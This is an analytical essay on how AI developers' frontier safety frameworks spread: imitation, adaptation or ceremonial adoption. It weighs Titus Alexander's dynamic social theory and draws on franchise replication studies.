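# Dynamic social theory and how safety frameworks spread among AI developers: imitation, adaptation or ceremony

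## Safety frameworks at AI developers and three ways a practice can spread

A safety framework is an AI developer's published policy on how it will test for and respond to severe risks from its most capable models. For example, a model might help someone build a biological weapon, or might itself carry out cyberattacks on essential infrastructure. Anthropic published the first framework in September 2023. Eleven other developers have since published their own, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft.

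The twelve frameworks look alike. Most cover the same few dangers, set levels of ability that call for extra protection, and explain what the company will do when a model reaches one of those levels. The companies may have copied one another, or they may have learned from a shared idea and worked out their own versions of it. Or they may have published what governments and the public wanted to see and carried on as before. Which of these happened matters to anyone who relies on the frameworks, which now includes lawmakers. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) reports that California requires large developers to publish a framework and that New York and Illinois have adopted similar laws.

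The spread of frameworks is also a test case for a much more general hypothesis, which the writer Titus Alexander calls dynamic social theory. He holds that institutions, by which he means any lasting, regular pattern of behaviour, embody knowledge of how society works, much as theories do in natural science. On his account, people copy or adapt an institution because it gives broadly predictable results.

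### What a safety framework contains

A typical framework centres on an if-then rule. METR (then called ARC Evals), a research non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, explained the idea with a biological example in *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023). Simplified, the rule is that if a model can give a novice real help in making a biological weapon, its developer must be able to block that help and protect the model from theft, and must hold back until it can.

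The rule starts from a threat model, which is a plausible path from the AI system to a catastrophe. In METR's example, a person with enough biology expertise could probably build a dangerous weapon today, and a future language model might make that expertise available to many more people through step-by-step help with laboratory procedures.

A capability threshold is the level of dangerous ability that calls for stronger safeguards. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) collects the companies' wording. Anthropic set one threshold at the ability to "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make and use such weapons. OpenAI set its threshold at "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to a novice, measured against the tools available in 2021. Because the assistance must be counterfactual, a model that only repeats what a novice could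 already have found in 2021 does not cross the threshold.

The company runs evaluations to find out whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic ran trials to measure how much the model helped novices and tested whether it could automate the work of acquiring a pathogen. A weak test can make a dangerous model look safe, so several frameworks also commit the company to drawing out a model's full ability. Most frameworks specify when testing will happen, typically during training, before release and again afterwards.

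METR's example then calls for two safeguards. The developer must prevent users, including its own staff, from getting the model to help with weapons, whether by monitoring users, restricting access or training the model to refuse. It must also keep the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) secure enough that nobody can steal them and run the model without those restrictions.

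The halting condition applies when a safeguard isn't ready, and it has two levels. If a developer cannot prevent misuse, it should not deploy the model, even internally. If it cannot secure the weights, it should protect them as well as it can and stop building further models with the same ability until its security is adequate. OpenAI has two comparable thresholds. A model at "High" needs safeguards before release, while a model at "Critical" needs them during development, whether or not the company plans to release it.

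METR allowed for one exception from the beginning. A developer that believed its rivals' progress was unacceptably dangerous, and had tried everything else, might in some scenarios continue its work. It would have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that this work was no longer safe. A provision like this, which lets a developer relax or reconsider a safeguard in light of what rivals do, is called a competitor clause. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which a panel of experts grades AI companies, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally, in some cases by making the pledges depend on what competitors do.

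Not every framework has all these parts. Cohere's sets no capability thresholds and covers more ordinary harms, such as malware and illegal discrimination.

### From one framework to twelve

*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) collects and dates every public version of the frameworks. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy came first, on 19 September 2023. METR published an account of the idea a week later, but it describes itself as the originator of the concept and had already been consulting with several parties, so the order of publication can't show who learned from whom. OpenAI released a trial version of its Preparedness Framework on 18 December 2023, and Google DeepMind released its Frontier Safety Framework on 17 May 2024.

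Four days later, at a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024, Britain and South Korea announced that sixteen companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists all sixteen, including the Chinese company Zhipu and the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024), only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had a detailed policy by then, so the other thirteen were promising to write one.

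The promise was voluntary but fairly specific. Under the text, archived by AGORA as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the companies had until the next summit, in France, to publish a framework on severe risks. They agreed to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be "intolerable" unless they reduced it, and to explain how they had chosen those thresholds. They also agreed to describe what they would do if they reached a threshold and, in the extreme, not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not bring the risk down. They could change their approach later if they publicly explained why.

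Two more developers published frameworks soon after the Seoul summit. Naver, a South Korean internet company, did so in June 2024, and Magic, a start-up building coding models, in July. No new developer published one for the next seven months. Then seven did so within fifteen days in February 2025, the month of the Paris summit: Meta on the 3rd, G42 on the 6th, Microsoft on the 8th, Amazon on the 9th, xAI (in draft) on the 10th, Cohere on the 11th and NVIDIA on the 17th.

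That brought the total to twelve, and it has not changed since. METR (2025) counted twelve developers with frameworks in both March and December 2025. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) wrote in *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* that the number of companies with frameworks had more than doubled during 2025. The whole increase came in those two weeks in February. Zhu's corpus of September 2026, the latest count, contains the same twelve developers.

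According to METR's running list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, four companies have joined the original sixteen signers: Magic, NVIDIA and the Chinese developers 01.AI and Minimax. In December 2025 the list showed six signers with nothing published: 01.AI, Minimax, Zhipu, Inflection AI, Mistral and the Technology Innovation Institute. IBM had summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. Six months later the Future of Life Institute still found no framework at Zhipu (now Z.ai) and was urging Mistral to publish one. It also found none at DeepSeek or Alibaba, which never signed. Any account of how frameworks spread therefore has to explain why adoption stopped suddenly after a sudden rush.

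### Imitation, adaptation and ceremonial adoption

Imitation means adopting a practice because others have it, without first judging whether it works in one's own case. A company that builds image software might include a threshold for biological weapons only because Anthropic and OpenAI each have one. This would be imitation even if the company then applied the threshold faithfully, because nobody there had asked whether it suited the company's products.

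A company adapts a practice when it changes it to fit its own risks, resources or experience. Magic's policy seems to be an example. The company builds coding models, and it lists cyberattacks and automated AI research first among its concerns, with biological weapons last as a potential addition.

In ceremonial adoption, a company adopts the visible form of a practice but its daily work changes little. It publishes a threshold but never runs a test that a model could fail, or it runs the test and releases the model whatever the result. Sociologists use the word "decoupling" for the gap between an organisation's formal rules and what it does.

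Imitation and adaptation describe where a framework's text came from, whereas ceremony describes what happened after publication, so the three are not quite rival answers to a single question. A company can copy a framework and then follow it, or write a thoughtful and original one and ignore it.

An outside observer has four kinds of evidence to go on, and each pattern should leave different traces in them.

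| | Imitation | Adaptation | Ceremonial adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Soon after a prominent rival publishes | When the company's own models or test results call for it | At summits, legal deadlines and moments of public attention |
| Wording | Shared phrases and categories, including some that fit the company badly | A shared outline, with different thresholds and reasons for them | General promises, wide discretion, few limits that a model could fail |
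| Revisions | Track changes that rivals have just made | Follow tests or incidents, tighten as well as loosen, and explain why | Loosen limits as models approach them, with little notice |
| Conduct | Standard tests, whatever the company's particular risks | Results change releases, security or spending | Releases go ahead as they would have done anyway |

None of these signs is conclusive, and the AI case has complications of its own.

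The timing of the frameworks published in February 2025 fits both ceremony and adaptation. Most appeared in the days around the Paris summit, with governments watching, which suggests ceremony, but a company that had spent nine months carefully adapting the idea would also have published at the deadline. The seven companies had little chance to copy one another in two weeks, though they had five earlier frameworks to work from. Companies that published without a deadline provide better evidence, but there are few of them. One is Magic, which was not among the original sixteen signers and published seven months before the summit.

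Similar wording is weaker evidence of copying than it seems, because the companies had common sources and may never have looked at each other's documents. By September 2023 METR was offering sample language for each part of a framework, and the Seoul text gave every signer much the same outline. Outside authors also helped. Siméon Campos, the founder of the risk-management organisation SaferAI, says in *The EU Code of Practice* (2025) that his group co-wrote G42's framework. In August 2025 METR released a complete example framework that anyone may reuse (METR, 2025). It came too late to shape the twelve first versions, but companies could have used it in later revisions. A clause that makes no sense for the company using it would be much better evidence of copying.

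Revisions that loosen a safety framework are hard to interpret. For example, a company might drop a testing requirement because its staff learned that the test was useless, or because the test became inconvenient. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria and, according to Zhu, found that an outsider cannot tell adaptation from weakening without a log of changes.

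Zhu suggests that we can make some progress by comparing what companies change with what they announce. Any large organisation will leave some changes unmentioned, because the people who write the announcement don't know about all of them. These omissions should affect tightened and loosened commitments alike. A company that keeps up a formal structure for outsiders has a reason to announce what it adds and say less about what it relaxes, so its omissions should be mostly loosened commitments. The test doesn't require anyone to guess at motives, but a lopsided pattern could also arise because staff are proudest of the new parts.

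Only a company's conduct can establish whether it adopted a framework ceremonially, and much of that conduct is private. If no model has come near a threshold, sincere and insincere companies will behave identically, so years of uneventful releases are weak evidence either way. Conduct is informative when following the framework would require the company to give something up, such as by delaying a release or funding an expensive security programme.

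A single company can show more than one pattern, and xAI is a plausible example. METR notes that xAI's framework relied heavily on numerical benchmarks, unlike most others. The December 2025 version, which Zhu quotes, made deployment depend on a dishonesty rate below one in two on the MASK test. This looks like adaptation. But the Future of Life Institute judged, from evidence up to June 2026, that xAI had no procedure connecting a breached threshold to a decision about deployment. If that is right, xAI adapted the document, but its practice remained ceremonial. The mix can also change, since a company that wrote a policy hurriedly for a summit may later give it staff, a budget and real tests.

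Unwritten norms also spread among developers. These are shared expectations about how developers should behave that no company has set down as policy. One example is that a developer should let outsiders test an important model before release. Unlike a framework, a norm has no date, publisher or text that anyone can compare with a previous version. An observer can detect it only from what companies regularly do and from the criticism that follows when one of them departs from it.

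Norms can be written down, as when the companies at Seoul affirmed a list of "current best practices" that included red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) and rewards for outsiders who report flaws. Practices can also exist without a framework. Z.ai has published none, but the Future of Life Institute credits it with meaningful arrangements for responding to incidents and for limiting threats from models it uses internally. The institute attributes Z.ai's rating largely to Chinese regulation rather than to the company's own leadership on safety. A count of published frameworks would miss those arrangements, and it would include a framework in full even if the company ignored it.

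## Titus Alexander's case that institutions are working theories of society

Titus Alexander, an independent scholar and educator in Britain, has published versions of dynamic social theory since at least 2019. In an essay for the Royal Society of Arts that January, Alexander described institutions as working models of their part of the social world, each one a hypothesis about how to achieve something. *Political Science and the Democratic Method* (Alexander, 2021) applied the idea to states, and *Unwrapping the McDonald's model* (Alexander, 2023) applied it to a restaurant chain. The fullest statement is *Social models as dynamic theories* (Alexander, 2025), published in Frontiers in Political Science.

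### Why look for theories in institutions

Unlike a theory about particles, a theory about people can change the behaviour it describes, because people may hear of it and respond. If an analyst publishes a reliable pattern in share prices, for example, traders will act on it and the pattern will probably disappear. Social scientists call this reflexivity. Alexander concludes that they can't build lasting theoretical models as physicists do, and that their theories lose relevance over time "like old organisational charts".

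He also thinks universities do only a small part of the world's social inquiry. He follows Charles Lindblom and David Cohen, who argued in 1979 that people solve many of society's problems through ordinary knowledge, by trying things and learning from one another, without professional researchers. Companies such as Amazon and Meta now collect vast amounts of data about people, and governments and political parties run large research operations. Yet governments typically spend only 10 to 25 per cent as much on social research as on the natural sciences, and policymakers leave many sound findings unused.

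Alexander therefore looks for lasting knowledge of society in the things people repeatedly do together. He writes that an institution is "the nearest thing to a reliable model in society". He believes that seeing an institution work persuades people faster than published research does. In *The power of a good example*, Alexander recalls that Aneurin Bevan, the minister who founded Britain's National Health Service, modelled it on a workmen's medical society in his constituency. Deng Xiaoping similarly drew on Singapore's model of economic development for China.

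This argument has a gap, because institutions are reflexive too. People change them as they learn, which is why Alexander calls them dynamic. If a company gets reliable results because its managers keep revising how it works, the reliability may depend on those managers and how they make revisions. Someone who copied the company as it stood on a given day would get neither the managers nor their methods.

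### Experiments, theories and public review

Alexander (2024) divided the hypothesis into three linked claims in the abstract of the accepted manuscript. The published version merges them into one, but they are easier to judge separately.

Alexander's first claim is that all human behaviour and institutions are everyday social experiments, which social research could improve. He credits the idea to Donald Campbell, a social researcher who saw government reforms as experiments and wanted to apply rules of evidence to them. Alexander's own standard is much looser, and almost anything people do repeatedly meets it. A school or a tax office counts as a "rough and ready" experiment even if nobody has set up a comparison group or decided what result would count as failure.

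The second claim, that institutions embody knowledge much as scientific theories do, matters most for the spread of safety frameworks. Alexander calls an institution a social model when others replicate, imitate or adapt it, and his examples range from saluting an officer to forms of government. Most of the knowledge in institutions is tacit, meaning people can use it without being able to write it all down. Alexander takes the term *phronesis*, Aristotle's word for practical wisdom, from the social scientist Bent Flyvbjerg, who urged other social scientists to learn from well-told cases and work on problems that matter to the public.

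Alexander draws on the philosopher Karl Popper to support his use of the word "theory". Popper wrote that an organism, "whether man or amoeba", has already adjusted to its environment by evolving an expectation or an organ, and that this adjustment is a preconscious form of developing a theory. On this view, an eye is something like a guess about light. Alexander extends the idea to institutions, but he doesn't show that they are tested in the same way as animals, which tend to die young if their "theory" is badly wrong. Taxes, force or habit can keep a badly designed institution going for centuries.

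The third claim is that citizens review institutions roughly as scientists review one another's papers. Elections, courts, journalism and public inquiries contribute to what Alexander calls the "democratic method". Alexander applied this claim to all institutions in the accepted abstract, but limits it to open societies in the published paper and acknowledges that powerful interests and unequal access to knowledge can distort the process. The comparison with peer review is also loose, because reviewers judge whether the evidence supports a conclusion, while voters may understand what an institution achieves and still want something else.

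### Five layers of knowledge

Alexander sorts the knowledge in an institution into layers, though he has not settled on how many. Alexander (2023), in *Can McDonald's tell us anything about the value of the social sciences*, counted at least nine. The 2025 paper allows for between five and nine and describes these five:

| Layer | What it contains | Examples from the paper |
|---|---|---|
| Physical infrastructure | Buildings and other physical surroundings that shape behaviour | Town halls, prisons, the palace that French presidents occupy |
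| Normative models | Rules, checklists, plans, training programmes and rules of thumb | Constitutions, laws, ministerial codes |
| Power structures | Who can do what, when and how | The checks and balances of liberal democracies |
| Mental models | Beliefs, values, theories, symbols and stories | The "Scandinavian model" of political economy |
| Real-time relationships | Emotions, motives, skills, trust and informal ties | Hidden core groups, personal connections |

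These sit within the natural environment, public infrastructure, other institutions and the wider culture. Alexander says the layers blend into and influence one another, and he leaves the details to other work.

Written rules belong to the normative layer, and Alexander warns that stated norms may be "out-of-date, inaccurate, or deliberately misleading" and that an institution may depend on bribery or cheating that no handbook mentions. He had already written in the 2019 essay that custom and practice are more important than any written handbook or policy.

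Alexander gives the example of two schools that serve the same community and have the same rules, funding and form of government. They may still have very different outcomes because their teaching, leadership and relationships with parents differ. Someone who read only the rules would expect the schools to perform alike.

### The Bruges bourse and McDonald's

Alexander's main historical example begins in fourteenth-century Bruges. He writes that merchants met at the Van der Beurse family's inn, where they raised money or traded shares in their ventures. In his account, these meetings became a formal institution in 1409, which "rapidly" became a model for the world's first stock exchanges. Much of Europe still calls an exchange a bourse.

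Historical sources support the copying but not the share trading. According to the NBB Museum, a museum of Belgium's central bank, merchants on the square outside the inn dealt mainly in goods, commercial information and bills of exchange, which were the main means of payment in international trade. In an early account quoted in *Constructing the Stock Exchange*, merchants who used the square went on to the fairs of Antwerp and called their meeting place there the "bourse". The NBB Museum says the word then spread from Antwerp into French, Italian, Spanish and German.

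The historian Lodewijk Petram writes in *From Bruges to Amsterdam* (2024) that Antwerp gave its merchants a purpose-built exchange in the sixteenth century, and that London, Rotterdam and Amsterdam then built their own with the same open courtyard and roofed galleries. Share trading on an exchange began in Amsterdam after 1602. The Dutch East India Company planned to operate for 21 years, while earlier companies had lasted only three or four. To reassure investors who might not want to tie up their money for that long, the company let them transfer their stakes to other people. Investors soon began trading their stakes in the places where they already traded goods.

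The corrected history is a better example of adaptation than Alexander's version. Merchants took the habit of meeting daily from one city to the next, and city governments copied a building. Almost two centuries after 1409, a provision in a company's register created a share market, which nobody could have predicted from what happened in Bruges.

Circumstances mattered as well. Bruges declined partly because its harbour silted up. Antwerp's trade collapsed in the 1580s, after a siege of almost fourteen months, because Dutch rebels closed the river Scheldt to its shipping. The exchange was still just as sound a way of doing business, but it could no longer bring Antwerp the same results.

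McDonald's has been replicated much more closely. The sociologist George Ritzer argued that the chain's principles of efficiency, predictability, calculability and control were coming to dominate society, including universities. Alexander objects that this analysis leaves people feeling powerless. He prefers to treat McDonald's as applied social science, a formula that delivers meals, jobs, celebrations and returns on investment in many countries. The formula also changes, and he notes that staff and customers far from headquarters came up with the Big Mac and the Filet-o-Fish.

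But McDonald's is unusual. The supplementary notes to the 2025 paper, also titled *Social Models as Dynamic Theories* (2024), describe it as one of the most tightly controlled models in the world. A new branch has the company's support, whereas a rival has to work out from the outside what makes the restaurant succeed. AI developers who read one another's safety frameworks are much more like the rival. Alexander says countless businesses use the McDonald's model, but he doesn't say how many succeeded.

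### How predictable a copy should be

Alexander claims that replicating an institution produces predictable outcomes, but he states this more strongly in some places than in others. In the 2025 paper, he first says that people replicate an institution in different contexts "to achieve roughly similar outcomes", then makes the stronger claim that experienced leaders can reproduce their own model elsewhere and get "largely predictable outcomes". He calls the outcomes at McDonald's "reliable", and in the 2023 summary he says that its formula "ensures consistent outcomes across continents".

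"Roughly similar" is easy to defend, because someone who copies a school will usually end up with a place where adults teach children. But that similarity is little help in predicting whether the children will learn to read. "Largely predictable" is a stronger claim, and it applies only when experienced leaders replicate their own model. A company that adopts a competitor's policy from a published document meets neither condition.

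Alexander doesn't say, for either version, how close an outcome must be to count as similar, what share of copies must succeed, or how long an observer should wait before judging. He adds in the supplementary notes that all models depend on specific conditions, which "may not be transferable". The claim then becomes that a copy will work much like the original if the relevant conditions are similar enough. That is plausible, but nobody can test it without saying in advance which conditions are relevant.

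Alexander compares the chain's dependence on stable conditions to space travel, which depends on the laws of physics being the same everywhere. He also cites Lindblom and Cohen's suggestion that the policy frameworks behind this stability are equivalent to paradigms, the historian Thomas Kuhn's term for the shared assumptions within which scientists work. Unlike the laws of physics, however, the laws that a restaurant chain relies on have to be maintained by governments, which can change them at any time.

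### Three problems inside the argument

Alexander states that he uses "institution", "organisation", "agency", "social model" and "dynamic theory" interchangeably for patterns of behaviour that continue over time. This conflicts with his definition of a social model, which requires that others copy it. A village custom that nobody has adopted elsewhere would be an institution but not a social model.

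The overlap could also make the hypothesis empty. If "dynamic theory" is only another name for an institution, institutions are dynamic theories by definition, and no evidence could count against the hypothesis. To make it testable, a researcher would need a way to identify the knowledge in an institution other than observing that the institution exists. One way would be to show that copies of an institution that include a particular routine do better than copies that leave it out.

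Alexander knows that his definition of an institution is simpler than most. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Institutions* follows a narrower usage from sociology, in which an institution combines people in roles with a set of social practices, as a school or a police force does. Alexander's broader definition is useful here because it covers both a company's formal safety policy and an unwritten expectation among developers. But it also makes it tempting to apply evidence about one kind of institution, such as fast-food outlets, to a different kind, such as governments.

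Alexander replies that the term "social model" is good enough for most purposes. For anyone who wants more precision, he suggests two Greek words, *thesmós* for an institution or custom and *theoría* for a conceptual theory. This distinction concedes part of his original claim, because a custom is something people do, not a statement that may be false. He also says that there are no "true" models, because there are always alternatives that suit other aims and circumstances. The analogy with science holds only in the practical sense that both theories and institutions help people get results.

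Alexander calls every real institution unique and warns that "apparent similarities are deceptive", yet he also relies on people replicating institutions with similar results. He addresses this tension by separating a "real-time" model, one particular institution at work, from a generic model, distilled from the lessons of many. Each McDonald's outlet is unique but follows the generic McDonald's model. According to the supplementary notes, outlets in Taiwan differ from those in Texas, and Alexander regards such differences as a frequent source of innovation.

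This removes the contradiction but raises another problem. In Alexander's list of layers, a generic model is a kind of mental model, so what spreads from place to place is largely an idea about an institution. He had turned to institutions because ideas about society go out of date. According to the notes, research papers "can never capture the complexity of a working model", and a written description that one company takes from another will presumably be incomplete too.

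The third problem is falsification. Alexander writes that particular models "are falsified if they fail", but people may continue or revive the generic model because they believe in it. By this rule, the failure of Antwerp's exchange in the 1580s falsified that particular model but not the generic one, which flourished in Amsterdam. But Antwerp's exchange failed because the river was closed, which is hardly evidence against having an exchange, even in Antwerp. And if no number of local failures can count against the generic model, belief in it no longer depends on evidence. Natural scientists also keep theories that have made some wrong predictions, but they can usually say what further results would make them abandon those theories.

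It is also unclear what counts as failure. Alexander says that institutions pursue several objectives at once and the people involved often disagree about them. He writes of political regimes that "the ultimate test is simply which regimes survive". But an institution can survive without succeeding, as he recognises when he says that 3,500 years of ancient Egyptian civilisation don't make divine kingship or slavery models to follow. A safety policy could likewise survive for years because it reassures the public, whether or not it makes anyone safer.

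### Proposed tests and outside scrutiny

Alexander presents this as a hypothesis that needs testing over a decade or more, and he proposes three ways scholars could test it. They could study the history of particular institutions to see how far those institutions experiment, pass on knowledge and serve as models for others. They could compare institutions with a similar purpose, share the better practices, and see whether the recipients get better outcomes over time. Or they could spend several years helping people improve their everyday knowledge of how society works, then assess whether this achieved more than traditional academic institutions do.

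The historical test would be hard to fail, because almost every institution has changed at some point, taught its members something and been imitated. Comparing similar institutions is more demanding, since the shared lessons might not help, but it mainly tests whether good advice improves results. The third proposal tests Alexander's programme for reforming social science, and that programme could succeed even if institutions are nothing like theories.

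None of the three directly measures whether a copied institution produces the same results as the original. To measure this, a researcher would choose the outcomes beforehand, then compare the original with its copies and with similar places that never adopted the institution. Studies of replicated programmes come closer to this design.

Dynamic social theory has received very little independent criticism, and no other scholar appears to have published a sustained critique or carried out one of the proposed tests. The journal published *Social models as dynamic theories* as a hypothesis and theory article. Ilia Murtazashvili of the University of Pittsburgh edited it, and Jay Derrick of University College London and John Ishiyama of the University of North Texas reviewed it. The reviewers' approval means they thought the hypothesis worth publishing, not that they had confirmed it. The older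 ideas that Alexander draws on, such as reflexivity and tacit knowledge, would be unaffected if his comparison with scientific theories turned out to be wrong.

### The layers of a safety framework

Alexander doesn't discuss AI safety frameworks in his writings on the theory. The analysis below extends his layers to them, and he might not agree with every step.

A published framework belongs to the normative layer. It contains the company's thresholds, testing schedules and promises. Any competitor can download it, but to achieve the same results, the competitor would also have to build the other four layers itself or get them in some other way.

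Power is the clearest case. A company's framework can require a particular executive or committee to approve a release. A second company can copy that requirement, but copying it won't give its own committee the standing to delay a product that the chief executive has already announced. The two documents would match even though only the first company's committee could stop a release.

Mental models are a little easier to pass on, since frameworks usually explain some of their reasoning. The people who set a threshold for help with biological weapons had an idea of who might misuse an AI model and which steps that person would find difficult. A company that adopts the threshold without that understanding can still apply it to today's models, but it will struggle to judge whether the threshold still makes sense when the models or the threats change.

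The infrastructure includes secure computers for the model's weights, systems for monitoring users, and the equipment and staff time for serious tests. A developer that copies a framework still has to pay for all of this. Relationships are even harder to see from outside. For example, a tester who finds something alarming has to believe that her manager will want to hear about it. A framework can't create that trust by requiring it, and a few bad experiences could destroy it without any change to the text.

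These layers can reach a company in other ways. New employees bring habits and ways of thinking from their previous employers, and outside advisers can pass on more than wording, as SaferAI may have done when it helped write G42's framework. Regulators can require a practice directly, which may be how Z.ai got parts of the practice without the document.

If the layers matter as much as Alexander thinks, two developers with nearly identical frameworks could behave quite differently, and similar wording would be poor evidence that safety practices had spread. But a defender of the theory could explain away any failure of a copied framework by saying afterwards that some other layer had been missing. To prevent this, observers would have to examine the other layers first, asking who can actually stop a release, how much the company has spent on security, and what happened to the last employee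 who reported a failed test. They would then predict which companies will keep to their frameworks when doing so becomes expensive.

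## Whether a copied institution produces the same results

Alexander used McDonald's to illustrate his claim that copying an institution brings predictable results, but he didn't measure how often the copies succeed. Management researchers came closer to measuring this when they followed thousands of outlets in another franchise chain over eleven years and recorded which ones closed. They found that close copying usually helped the outlets. Development researchers have studied a harder kind of copying, in which the governments of poor countries adopt the laws and organisations of rich ones, and found that close copying changed very little for many of those governments.

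### Franchises that stay close to the plan

Much of the franchise research builds on a theory that Winter and Szulanski set out in *Replication as Strategy* (2001). By replication they mean opening and running a large number of similar outlets, which companies in more than 60 industries were doing by then. *Replication as Strategy* describes two phases, whereas other scholars had tended to see replication as the exploitation of a simple formula. A company first explores, trying out and refining a business model, and only then stabilises the model and reproduces it on a large scale. The paper doesn't test statistically how often copies succeed.

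Winter and Szulanski use the term "Arrow core" for what such a company is trying to reproduce. Foss's *Tracking a Moving Arrow Core* (2009) describes it as the full and correct specification of the features worth replicating and the settings that suit them best. Nobody knows this specification in advance, so a company works from a template, its best approximation, and learns from experience which parts matter. Until it knows, it has reason to copy even features that seem irrelevant. Intel uses the same wall paint in all its chip plants to keep defects down, according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *How to Replicate Success*.

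In *Presumptive adaptation and the effectiveness of knowledge transfer*, Szulanski and Jensen (2006) report an in-depth field study of how adherence to a franchise's recommended practices affected the growth of its network in a new country. Adapting the practices early stalled growth, while following the original closely led to remarkably rapid growth.

Their explanation is that the original helps diagnose problems. If a new shop closely matches a successful one and still loses money, its owner can look for differences between the two. An owner who has already changed the prices, staff and services can't tell whether the problem is the plan, the changes or the local market.

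Long field studies are good at showing how a transfer went wrong. For example, Szulanski, Jensen and Lee (2003), in *Adaptation of Know-how for Cross-border Transfer*, followed the transfer of franchising know-how from the United States to Israel for five years. But a study of one transfer can't show how often early adaptation fails.

*Growing through copying* (Szulanski and Jensen, 2008) used data from 23 countries on Mail Boxes Etc., a chain of shops offering postal and business services. The company sold people the right to build a franchise network in their own country and gave each of these master licensees a 52-week plan with 335 steps. According to BYU News' *When innovation hurts*, licensees who followed another tenth of the plan, about 33 more steps, opened 20 more stores over eight years. A licensee who completed the whole plan could expect 163 more stores than the average licensee,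 who completed about half. At a constant 20 stores per tenth, the difference would be only about 100, which suggests that the estimated gain grew as licensees neared full compliance.

The Austrian licensee thought the market was too unlike America's for the plan to work, and recruited more educated franchisees who could innovate. These franchisees wanted a higher return than the business could provide, so fewer people joined and growth slowed. The Canadian licensee also doubted that the American model suited his country, but he copied it exactly for four years before adapting it, and his network became the second largest in the company.

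These results are correlations, and the licensees chose how closely to follow the plan. Those in difficult markets had more reason to depart from it, so some of them might have grown slowly anyway. The benefit of exact copying also disappeared after about eight years, when catering to local markets became more important.

In *Reproducing Knowledge*, Winter, Szulanski and colleagues (2012) studied individual outlets rather than national networks, asking whether those that departed from the template were more likely to fail. MIT Sloan Management Review gives figures from a 2007 conference version of the study, which covered nearly 2,500 American outlets of a chain selling office supplies, photocopying and other business services. All of them opened between 1991 and 2001, and 111 closed in that period, after an average of 3.4 years.

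Head office recommended twelve standard products and a share of sales for each, from 36 per cent for the most important down to 2 per cent for the least. The researchers measured how far each outlet's sales departed from this mix. They controlled for the outlet's size, past growth, changes of ownership and local competition. An outlet one standard deviation further from the recommended mix was about twice as likely to fail.

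Outlets with an unusual mix also tended to sell products that weren't on the list at all, which suggests that their owners had deliberately moved away from the template. The unusual mix alone might only have reflected what local customers wanted. Outlets that made a higher share of their sales from these extra products also had twice the risk of failure.

Twice the risk of closure is a large effect, but fewer than one outlet in twenty closed, so most of those that strayed from the template probably survived. Some owners may also have added new products because they were already in trouble, and controlling for past growth only partly deals with this. The researchers had no cost figures, so they couldn't tell whether the outlets that followed the template most closely were the most profitable. They don't name the chain, but its services closely resemble those of Mail Boxes Etc. If it is the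 same company, much of the best evidence for exact copying comes from a single business.

Two other studies from this group of researchers show that adaptation makes copying harder but can sometimes help. In *Stickiness and the Adaptation of Organizational Practices*, Jensen and Szulanski analysed 122 transfers of good practice within companies and found that adaptation made transfers across borders more difficult. In a doctoral dissertation, Jensen (2006) found that units that adapted a standard business model moderately did better than those that adapted it very little or a great deal. However, any adaptation early or late in a unit's life was harmful.

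Copies need upkeep, and a company can weaken its earlier ones by making new ones too quickly. *Dual Demands, Attention, and Organizational Learning* (Ringov, Asija and colleagues, 2026) uses ten years of monthly data from thousands of outlets of a large American franchise. The chain's area managers had to open new outlets while checking that existing ones still followed the required routines. When they opened outlets faster, the existing ones in their area followed the routines less closely. Experience reduced this effect but, according to Esade's *Can companies grow too fast?*, didn't eliminate it.

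### Why a nearly correct copy can fail

The franchise studies show that departing from a template is risky, but not why. *Imitation of Complex Strategies* (Rivkin, 2000) offers an explanation using a mathematical model. The model leaves out the usual obstacles to imitation, such as a rival's lack of resources, so that only complexity can hinder it. It varies how many elements a strategy has and how much they depend on one another.

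Suppose a restaurant succeeds because it combines a short menu, a small kitchen and staff who can learn the job in a day. A competitor that builds the small kitchen but keeps its long menu may end up worse off than before, because the small kitchen helps only in combination with the other two.

The competitor could try to work out the best combination for itself. With twenty elements and two options for each, there are more than a million combinations. Rivkin proves that finding the best one belongs to a class of problems that no known method solves efficiently as they grow. The competitor might instead change one element at a time and keep whatever helps. In the model, firms that do this soon get stuck at a "local peak", where any single change makes things worse even though a very different combination would be much better.

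Copying the whole strategy avoids this search, but when the elements interact strongly, even small copying errors substantially worsen the results. Rivkin uses this to explain why some successful strategies remain unmatched "even though they are open to public scrutiny".

Small copying errors add up quickly, as a simple calculation separate from Rivkin's model shows. Suppose that an institution has twenty interlocking elements and works only if all of them are right. If a copier independently gets each one right with probability 0.95, the chance of getting all twenty right is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 per cent. The average copy would have nineteen correct elements and look almost perfect to a visitor, yet nearly two copies in three would fail. If the probability for each element were 0.99, the chance of getting all twenty right would rise to about 82 per cent.

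This calculation assumes that getting one element wrong does not change the chance of getting another wrong. In practice errors often occur together, because a copier who misunderstands the institution will get several elements wrong. Half of all copiers might have trained at the original and get each element right with probability 0.99, while the other half have only read the manual and get each right with probability 0.91. The average would still be 0.95, but about 48 per cent of the copies would now be completely correct. If all the errors had one common cause, so that a copier got either everything right or everything wrong, the figure would be 95 per cent.

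Dependence between errors can also reduce the number of copies that work. If every copy had exactly one error, in a random place, each element would still be right 95 per cent of the time, but no copy would work. The accuracy of each element is therefore a poor guide to how many copies will work unless one also knows how the errors are related.

The assumption that every element is essential matters just as much. If each element did some good by itself, a copy with nineteen of the twenty would deliver about 95 per cent of the benefit. Franchise outlets seem to fall between these two cases. Departing from the product mix made failure more likely but far from certain, which is hard to reconcile with a model in which a single error makes the whole copy fail.

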